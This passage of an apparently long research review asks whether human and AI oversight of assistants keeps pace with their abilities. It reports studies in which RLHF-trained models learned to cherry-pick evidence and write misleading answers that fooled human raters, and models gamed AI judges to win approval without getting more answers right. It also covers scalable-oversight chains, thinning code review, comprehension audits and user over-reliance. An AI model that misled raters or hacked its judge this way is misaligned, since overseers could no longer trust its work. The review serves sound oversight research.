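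The percentages in the table already assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose both roles gain one point per point of general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able attacker. It then has an even chance against an attacker that is 400 general points stronger. With one model halfway between them, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each step and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds in 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%, of cases. With four steps, this falls to 52%, because each step is another chance to fail. If an overseer has no advantage over an equally able attacker, a chain lowers the chance of success from 9% with one step to 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%, with two.

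This is the clearest calculation yet of how oversight might scale, but it depends on strong assumptions. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps of oversight and used them to calculate the results for chains. They assumed that the fitted lines continue beyond the models they tested, that no role reaches its upper limit, and that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. The attackers were early-2025 models told to cheat. The study measured the models' general ability by users' votes, which sycophancy can inflate.

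Advice also differs from these games, which each have an opponent trying to win and a rule for deciding who won. An assistant that forgets the shift manager's sick pay isn't trying to beat anyone, and there is no such rule for judging its advice, so the 9.4% doesn't estimate how often people would catch bad advice. The more useful result is that overseers and attackers can improve at different rates, and the difference varies by task.

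### Training that makes mistakes more convincing

The attackers in those games had instructions to deceive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary training can produce misleading answers without such instructions. The study used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People judged output from each model before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

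| | Questions, reward model for this task | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but they learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to write. People spent slightly longer checking programs after the training than before, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often, so the flawed reward was the likely cause.

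These models are now very old, and the reward for programs came from the two simplest tests for each problem, used as a stand-in for real human feedback. The experiment still shows that the shortfall can grow as a single model is trained, while its raters stay the same.

AI judges have the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on school mathematics, using the models' own verdicts as the reward. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to approve each one.

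Making the judge commit to its own answer first worked much better, cutting its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself, so its rate of false acceptance can't exceed its own error rate. This protects well on questions the judge can answer, but less well as they become too hard for it. The method is also harder to apply to advice, because two sound answers to the shift manager may not match.

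Zhou also showed that the gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that are correct can't be larger than the share that are wrong. In one test where the models could reason step by step, about 84% of their answers were right and the gap was only 9 points. A more accurate assistant therefore leaves less room for judge hacking, at least until people start asking it harder questions.

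### The judge's skill or its distance from the model

If the capability gap drives judge hacking, each new model will make it worse unless the judge improves as well. Kenton and colleagues gave some reason to expect this, since their model hacked a weakened judge faster. But weakening a judge lowers its skill and also widens the gap between it and the model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these two effects by pairing two small models with judges of different sizes and families, in 12 combinations. The judges saw solutions to school mathematics problems and judged whether the final answer was correct, without an answer key and without writing out their reasoning.

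Wang measured the gap as

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(s / (1 − s))

where a is the judge's AUROC, here a measure of how well its scores separate right solutions from wrong ones, and s is the share of problems the model solves. For a judge with a = 0.844 and a model with s = 0.33, the gap is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40 in the judge's favour.

The other measure, the fooled fraction, is the rise in the judge's false acceptance rate as a share of the largest possible rise. If a judge accepts 26.5% of wrong answers at the start and 86% later, the fooled fraction is (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265), or about 0.81.

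Wang had chosen two comparisons in advance. If the gap set the pace, the judge with the larger lead should have held out longer in each. (The sizes are in billions of parameters.)

| Comparison | Judge | Model | Judge's lead | Training steps until fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Later fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
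| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

Both times, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner than the more skilled judge. Across all 12 combinations, more skilled judges also ended up less deeply fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone didn't guarantee that a judge would be less fooled, since the fooled fraction among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 depending on the model family.

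None of the models gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy on new problems. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judge had limited the gain for that model at least.

Wang acknowledges that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, which is a more serious limitation for supervising future assistants. In the one exception, the smaller judge solved about as many problems as the model, so that case didn't really test a weak judge. The results are a reason for developers to invest in better judges, but they don't show that a judge of fixed skill, such as a person, can judge ever stronger models well.

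### What reviewers do when the work piles up

Most of the evidence on volume and delay comes from software, where agents write code and people are supposed to check it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in summer 2025. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. That is a concern if Mitchell and colleagues are right that reviewing the output alone doesn't reliably catch agents' mistakes.

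Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code and there was so much of it. They also felt they had to check everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else. They had adopted four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
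- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer still read and approved every line of serious software. Another had released a feature in a programming language he had only just started using, after reviewing lines that "looked legit". His shortcut is the most worrying for advice, because people trust the agent most where they are least able to check it. The shift manager would do the same if she checked the mortgage figures but took the employment law on trust.

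Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these shortcuts are necessary adaptations, not laziness. Their participants mostly gave agents small tasks and worked for well-funded companies, so review may be harder elsewhere.

Larger studies don't show a steady decline in review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agent-written code changes that projects accepted without review fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the rate for changes written by people. But a review doesn't always involve a person. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), other AI agents alone reviewed 58% of the agent-written changes that received a review, and people alone reviewed 8%.

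Reviewing agents' code also takes more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code written by people. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that changes affecting security waited longer than other changes, with a median of 5.1 hours against 1.7 hours for the agent Claude Code. These reviews also involved more discussion and more corrections, so a delay can reflect careful review.

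The best evidence that human review is becoming less thorough comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which studied open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and a somewhat smaller share of those that did. But the number of comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its earlier level for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes that showed signs of it.

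These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code, since 1/2.83 is about 35%. The comparison is rough because the figures describe different groups of contributors and changes. Fewer comments for the same amount of code could also mean that the code has fewer faults. Still, a developer who tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have seen almost no difference.

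### Testing whether people still understand the work

AI companies face the same pressure in their own research. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose comprehension audits, which test the people responsible for a piece of work instead of the work itself:

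1. An independent auditor chooses a finished piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it.
2. At short notice, the auditor invites the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.
3. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to answer. They don't have to explain things that nobody in the field understands, such as why a model behaves as it does.
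4. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the people responsible can show that they understand it.

A company could detect a widespread problem with few audits. If people had lost their understanding of a quarter of the work, the company would have a 99% chance of finding at least one case by auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces of work. If the figure were 5%, it would need 90 audits for the same chance.

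According to Wang's paper, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the manuscript, while Wang designed each stage, checked every number and read the samples of answers. An auditor might look into this account, and would ask Wang to explain the analysis without help.

No company has tried these audits. People might cram for them, and auditors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues try to limit both problems with short notice, outside supervision of the auditors and a rule against punishing individuals. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully, so the prospect of an audit might itself encourage more careful checking.

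Passing the audit would show that people understand what they built, but not that it works. A team that trains an assistant on employment questions could explain every step and still not know that the assistant's answers leave out sick pay. The auditor could at least ask how the team would discover such an omission.

### Better critics, and what to measure

The main reply to all these worries is that a better model is also a better critic. If developers use each new model to criticize its own answers, the critic improves without extra effort, and it can read every output immediately. This would deal with most of the problems of volume and delay. It might also improve the quality of oversight, since overseers gained more from general ability than attackers did in most of Engels's games.

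The reply is weaker where the critic and the assistant make the same mistakes. Zhou's panel shows that adding judges from other model families doesn't fully solve this. The person who makes the final decision also has to recognize when a criticism is right, and that ability doesn't improve with each release. So the shortfall shrinks only if the critic's ability to expose mistakes in terms the person can check improves faster than the assistant's ability to make mistakes look right. Nobody has measured how fast either ability improves for advice.

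*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. It concludes that automation could widen or narrow the gap. A company may have the staff and tools for careful review but not use them, so its capacity for oversight is not a good measure of the oversight it achieves.

To measure quality, a developer could give each new model the same set of questions with known or planted faults and have similar raters judge the answers with help from the newest critic. The developer should report the share of answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that raters accept. Suppose today's assistant is wrong on 20% of questions and raters accept 40% of its wrong answers, so they accept 80 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If its successor is wrong on 10% and raters accept 60% of those answers, they accept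 60 per 1,000. Users are better off, although raters catch a smaller share of mistakes. If raters instead accept 90%, they accept 90 per 1,000, and users are worse off than with today's assistant.

The set should also include new questions as people ask more of the assistant. Otherwise, falling error rates on old questions could hide a growing shortfall on the new ones. Researchers could separate the effect of raters' skill from that of the capability gap by repeating Wang's design with human raters, having novices and specialists judge both weak and strong models.

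For volume, the useful figures are the share of consequential outputs that a person examined and the time spent on each. For delay, the time a fault goes unnoticed matters more than the time an output waits for review. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues (2026) to record how many defects an organization finds and how long each took to discover, grouped by severity. Faults in advice could take a long time to discover. The shift manager would notice the missing sick pay when she fell ill and no payment came, and the developer would hear about it only if she went back and told the assistant.

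## Do users trust the assistant when it is right and only then?

Some mistakes will get past the developer's raters, critics and audits, and then only the user can catch them. A shift manager using the assistant, for example, has to reject its advice when it is wrong and still accept it when it is right. Most experiments on whether people can do this use puzzles and quiz questions, and the results depend heavily on whether people find out afterwards which answer was right.

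As with raters, average accuracy isn't enough to show whether a user trusts the assistant only when it is right. For example, two people might ask an assistant the same 100 questions, of which it answers 90 correctly. If one always follows it, while the other checks its answers and catches some errors but also rejects some correct answers, both could end up with the same accuracy.

| | Always follows | Checks |
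|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 90) | 90 | 82 |
| Wrong advice caught and corrected (out of 10) | 0 | 6 |
| Right answers in total | 90 | 88 |

The follower gets more answers right on average but catches none of the assistant's errors. If an update made the assistant right only 60 times in 100, the follower would also drop to 60 right answers, while the checker, behaving as before, would still get about 79.

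Researchers measure over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) separately from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because someone who had already reached the same answer would otherwise seem to be relying on the AI.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They tested for it in three experiments with 1,372 people. In the main one, 359 people in a laboratory attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way.

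People who had the chatbot opened it on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8%. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without it. The two settings were about equally common, so people with the chatbot averaged roughly 51%, and a reader who saw only that average would have concluded that the chatbot helped.

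The 79.8% somewhat overstates how far people deferred to the chatbot, because its wrong answer was the intuitive one, which many people would have given anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it also includes people who never opened the chat. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people's confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

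In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how access to AI affects whether people answer a question or decline. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline. They chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask it.

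When people were not rewarded for accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. People who could consult the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it. Results were similar whether people had to ask for the advice or it appeared automatically, as it does above many search results.

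Money helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They asked the AI less often and got more answers right when they had access to it. In the first experiment that reminded them of the payment at every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time and were right 16% of the time, which leaves 76% wrong. Their average result per question was

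10 × (0.16 − 0.76) = −6 cents

Under the same payment, people without AI declined 41% of the time and were right 27% of the time, so they lost about half a cent per question.

Trusting a fluent answer over one's own guess about a film may be reasonable in general, even though it failed here. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Nobody told them how they were doing, and many had presumably used assistants that answer most factual questions correctly. In the same study, stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often got most of these questions right. The rise in confidence is harder to justify, since participants had no evidence that this particular AI could answer the film questions correctly.

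### What feedback teaches

People might trust an assistant less after seeing it fail. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of these with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was usually GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for whichever answer they assigned.

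The third experiment is the most informative. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The last conversation was about the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and both advisers argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many participants they persuaded to abandon the right answer.

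| Adviser's record | Participant saw correct answers | Participant did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times out of four | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times out of four | 21% | 48% |

People learned which adviser deserved their trust when they got feedback, but apparently not without it. The difference between 38% and 48% without feedback could easily be due to chance.

But feedback also made people more likely to accept a good adviser's mistake. When an adviser with a previously perfect record gave a wrong answer, 67% of the people who had seen that record confirmed gave up their own right answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Jones and colleagues did not set out to test this comparison, but with around 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. People learned from feedback how good the adviser was in general, which didn't help them notice that it was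 now wrong. A real assistant is much more like the helpful adviser than the unhelpful one, so a user who keeps track of its record may become more likely to accept its occasional mistakes.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Even someone who felt sure had good reason to reconsider after watching the adviser get four out of four right.

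When the last question was instead one people felt unsure about, as in the first two experiments, advisers were even more persuasive. With feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded 95% of people and the unhelpful one 61%. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. People who had seen the unhelpful adviser fail four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most still took its advice. Lee and See described this gap between trust and reliance for older machines.

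The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while the human advisers persuaded 50%. Trust in the AI started high and fell only when people saw it make mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and the assistant to earn their trust.

True answers were somewhat more persuasive than false ones, but mainly when people were already confident. For a participant who was 90% sure, an AI arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points more likely to succeed than one arguing for a falsehood. For a participant who was 50% sure, the difference was about 1 point. People usually consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, and that is where true answers had almost no advantage in the study. Self-reported expertise didn't protect people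 from being misled, though those who liked thinking hard were more resistant.

Feedback and money together also reduced over-reliance in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed right advice slightly more often. They were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, which the averages in Jones's table can't show.

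But the reward and feedback improved people's unaided work just as much. Accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot rose from 42% to 64%, and accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 31% to 46%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points without the reward and feedback and 19 points with them. The larger drop may be due to chance, because each person solved only one puzzle unaided, but there is no sign that the drop shrank. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the feedback.

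### What planted errors can show

In all these experiments, the researchers made the AI wrong on purpose: about half the time in Shaw and Nave's, nearly always in Marcoccia's, and depending on the participant's group in Jones's. This is the only practical way to collect many errors quickly, and it lets researchers conclude that the wrong advice caused the wrong answers. It doesn't show how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use, which also depends on how often the assistants are wrong. If people accept 80% of wrong advice and an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, it misleads them on 4 questions in 100.

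The 80% might itself change with a better assistant. Suppose a user feels some doubt about 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of the assistant's answers are wrong, 86% of those doubts are justified, and the user soon learns to act on them. If only 5% are wrong, the calculation is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24

so three doubts in four turn out to be unfounded. A user who learns from experience will then start to ignore them, and will accept a larger share of the errors that remain. These figures are invented, but they give a reason to expect over-reliance to increase as assistants improve, which is what people who worry about weakening oversight predict. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

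Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Jones's models had instructions to persuade people of falsehoods, and sometimes stopped arguing for an assigned answer when it was too hard to defend. An assistant that accidentally omits the shift manager's sick pay isn't trying to persuade her of a falsehood. She may find its advice easier to question, because it won't argue back, or harder, because it contains no false statement to catch.

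### Trusting too little

Rejecting good advice also does harm, and it does more harm the better the AI is, as when reviewers overturn right answers. If an assistant is right 90 times in 100, a user who rejects 40% of its right answers discards 36 of them. That user would do better to accept every answer, unless their own answers are nearly as good as the assistant's.

Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors often rejected an AI's correct diagnoses when these contradicted their own. In their experiments, each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, made a final decision, learned who was right and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that contradicted their own when trust was low, and 40% at other times. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong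 diagnoses when trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

The doctors had some reason to resist the AI's advice, since they were right 74% of the time on their own and the AI was right 71% of the time. But they dismissed advice they needed once the AI had disappointed them a few times, and accepted its mistakes after a few successes. A general campaign to make people more sceptical of AI would lead many of them to reject good advice instead of accepting bad advice.

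Users who distrust an assistant also spend time checking its answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never checked. Checking depended more on people's existing views of chatbots, such as how far they trusted them, than on anything about the particular answer.

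The shift manager could make this mistake too. If the assistant correctly advises her to ask for day shifts before resigning, and she ignores the advice because she has heard that chatbots make things up, she may give up a job she could have kept.

### Remedies that separate good advice from bad

A change to the interface helps only if it makes people reject more wrong advice without also rejecting too much right advice. Suppose a warning lowers people's acceptance of wrong advice from 80% to 60%, but also lowers acceptance of right advice from 90% to 75%. Out of 1,000 answers from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people would accept 20 fewer wrong answers and reject 135 more right ones.

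*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Bo and colleagues that compared three changes to a language model's advice on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates: a disclaimer, highlighting, and wording that implied the answer without stating it. The changes reduced how much wrong advice the 400 participants accepted, but generally didn't make their reliance more appropriate.

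General disclaimers have the weakest record. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. This is unsurprising, since the same warning appears on every answer and so doesn't help users decide which ones to doubt. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. A note that the assistant often overlooks benefits that depend on having a job would help the shift manager more than a general warning.

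Stating a confidence level for each answer can help users decide which ones to trust, but only if the level is accurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI that displayed its confidence. When the confidence was well calibrated, the AI's advice improved people's accuracy by 20%. When it was poorly calibrated, the improvement was 2% and may have been zero. High confidence led people to accept wrong answers, and low confidence led them to reject right ones. People also found the system more useful when it expressed high confidence, so a developer that trains on user satisfaction has a reason to let the displayed confidence rise.

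Words such as "I'm not certain" express the same information less precisely. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that users judge a model's accuracy better when the wording of its explanations matches its internal confidence. For the shift manager, this can work only for the parts of the advice that someone can check, not for the recommendation to resign.

Sources help because they make answers easier to check. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, probably because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. But people sometimes trust an answer more because it has citations, even when the citations barely support it.

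Mitchell and colleagues suggest another possible remedy, which is to have people write down their own view first. Shaw gives everyday users the same advice in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. This clearly isn't enough alone, because all of Jones's participants had committed to an answer and a confidence level beforehand, and the advisers still changed many of their minds. But every group in those experiments took this step, so the results don't show whether it gave any protection.

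Srinivasan and Thomason adapted the AI's help to each participant's trust. When trust was low, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%, though these are the best results from groups of 20 or 30 people. The approach works against both over-reliance and under-reliance, whereas making people pause before deciding reduced only over-reliance.

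An assistant that argues against its own advice whenever users trust it too much would be difficult to build into a consumer product. The participants reported their trust after every problem, and when the researchers tried to infer it from behaviour, they couldn't reliably identify when it was high or low. The participants also learned the right answer every time, so they could adjust their trust according to whether the assistant had been right. Consumers might also leave such an assistant for one that doesn't argue against its own advice.

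A friendly tone, by contrast, increases over-reliance. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned people to a warm or a neutral chatbot, and those with the warm one agreed more often with its wrong answers. In Jones's conversations, advisers that opened with flattery were more likely to persuade people, but the flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause. Developers could therefore reduce over-reliance somewhat by training assistants to be less charming, even if users like them less.

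### What people check in real conversations

People in experiments answer the questions they are given, whereas users of a real assistant decide for themselves what is worth checking. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied such users in 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, drawn from two public collections of conversations. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified each of these replies as accepting the answer and moving on, asking for evidence or confirmation, or disputing the answer.

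Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers, more than the laboratory results might lead one to expect. The rate varied widely between conversations, and in a tenth of the longer ones users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were most common in technical help (14%) and searches for information (12%), compared with only 5% in writing tasks.

Feedback may explain part of this pattern. Someone who tries a suggested fix and sees the same error message knows the advice failed and can tell the assistant. A user whose letter is rewritten badly gets no such signal. Biswas and Lin didn't test this explanation, and people who ask for technical help may simply be more used to disputing a computer's answers.

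The answers seldom gave users much to check. About 32% appealed to an authority, with words such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.3% contained a web address. The program that detected these appeals was often wrong, but even allowing for its errors, they were roughly 10 to 20 times as common as links. The saved records may also have lost some sources that users saw on the screen, but a user who wanted to check what "experts recommend" would still often have had to find the source themselves.

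Hedges made little difference to how users reacted. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support, relative to accepting it, and 4% more likely to dispute it. Links, hedges and other features of an answer predicted the user's reaction only slightly better than chance, with a score of 0.55 where 0.5 is guessing. The type of request and the point in the conversation predicted it a little better, at 0.59. Yazan and colleagues likewise found in their experiment that whether people check an answer has more to do with the person and the task than with the answer.

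That is a problem for appropriate reliance, because people whose checks don't depend on the answer can't concentrate them on wrong answers. But the conversations can't show how well people directed their checks at wrong answers. Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers were right, so a user who disputed one may have been correcting an error or introducing one. They also couldn't see users who checked elsewhere, or who read the answer and left without replying.

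Many of the checks they could see were weak, since asking an assistant whether it is sure only returns the question to the system that made the claim. Asking a different assistant may be better. In Yazan's experiment, people who consulted another AI were more accurate, while those who searched the web were not. But the people who chose to consult a second assistant may have differed in other ways, and two assistants with the same blind spot will agree. For a question like the shift manager's, a second assistant would help only if it mentioned sick pay.

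### Advice whose results come late

Jones's participants learned how far to trust an adviser only when they received feedback, which judgement tasks seldom provide. Jones and colleagues give three reasons. Feedback on financial, dietary or career advice arrives late. The outcome of a job application or a business decision depends on many things besides the advice. Some questions, such as those about relationships, never get a definite answer.

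All three apply to the shift manager, and she would learn little about the assistant even from a clear result. To distinguish an adviser that is right 90% of the time from one right 70% of the time, she would need around 25 decisions with clear outcomes. Few people make that many major decisions in a lifetime, and the assistant would have changed several times over that period.

She would get quick feedback on some of the details, and this could make matters worse. Suppose she looks up her notice period, recalculates her mortgage payments and finds the assistant right both times. A record like this made Jones's participants more willing to give up a right answer, but it shows only that the assistant is good at facts and sums. If she then trusts its recommendation, which she can't check, it will be because the details were correct. No experiment has tested this directly, although a simple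 one could use advice containing several correct facts and one badly judged conclusion.

The experiments also leave out much of what makes her decision hard. Puzzles and film questions have right answers and low stakes, and people rarely care which answer is right. She might check more carefully because the decision matters to her, or less carefully because she is tired and wants to hear that she can leave. Shaw told Dolan that his experiments demonstrate the effect cleanly but don't fully describe how people use AI in daily life, and that the next studies should be in medicine, law and education.

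Blanchard and colleagues found few studies in real settings. They also note that researchers usually measure whether people followed the advice, and seldom whether they doubted it or tried to check it. The difference between doubting and checking matters because a user who never doubts an answer needs a prompt to look again, while one who doubts it but can't tell whom to ask needs a source or a person. None of the studies varied the subject of the question to test whether people are more careful with medical or legal advice than with trivial matters.

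Researchers can't ethically give people bad advice on purpose, so a field study could use mistakes that assistants already make. Specialists would review conversations from consenting users to find answers with a serious fault. If 5% of answers had one, they would need to read about 4,000 to find 200. The researchers would then ask those users, and 200 others who had received sound advice, what they had decided, whether they had doubted the answer and where they had checked it. Their responses would show how often users relied on faulty advice and how often on sound advice, each to within about 7 percentage points. The researchers would have to ask soon after the conversation and then correct any faulty advice before the user acted on it, for example by telling a shift manager about sick pay before she handed in her notice.

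## Does using the assistant weaken the skills that checking needs?

Researchers who think oversight weakens by default expect people who rely on the assistant to become worse at checking it, in three steps:

1. People who hand work to an assistant get less practice at it.
2. With less practice, they lose skill or never acquire it.
3. With less skill, they catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

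Researchers have mostly tested the first two steps together, by giving AI help to some randomly chosen people and then testing everyone without it. There is less evidence on the third step, and no study seems to have followed the same people through all three.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, distinguishes between deskilling (losing a skill), never-skilling (failing to acquire it) and mis-skilling (learning the AI's mistakes as if they were correct). An experienced employment lawyer is at risk of deskilling, while a trainee is at risk of never-skilling and mis-skilling.

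### Ten minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems, and in the third they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US university entrance test. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar, and in the fraction experiments the researchers had given it the answers. After about ten minutes the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

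| Experiment | People in the analysis | Solved alone: AI group, control | Skipped: AI group, control | Effect on solving (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% (not significant) | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% | −0.42 |

Here d is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread between individuals, and 0.2 is usually considered small.

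The first experiment probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the assistant appeared. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost a sidebar before the final problems. The gap in solve rates between the groups was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment.

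Ten minutes is too short for adults to forget how fractions work, so the control group was probably better practised by the end and the AI group less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder than before. They tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

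How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, when people later worked alone, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the control group, which never had an assistant. But people chose how to use it, and abler or keener people had probably chosen to work without it. The 37 who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, and an unused assistant is unlikely to have made them better at fractions.

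### Learning something new with AI help

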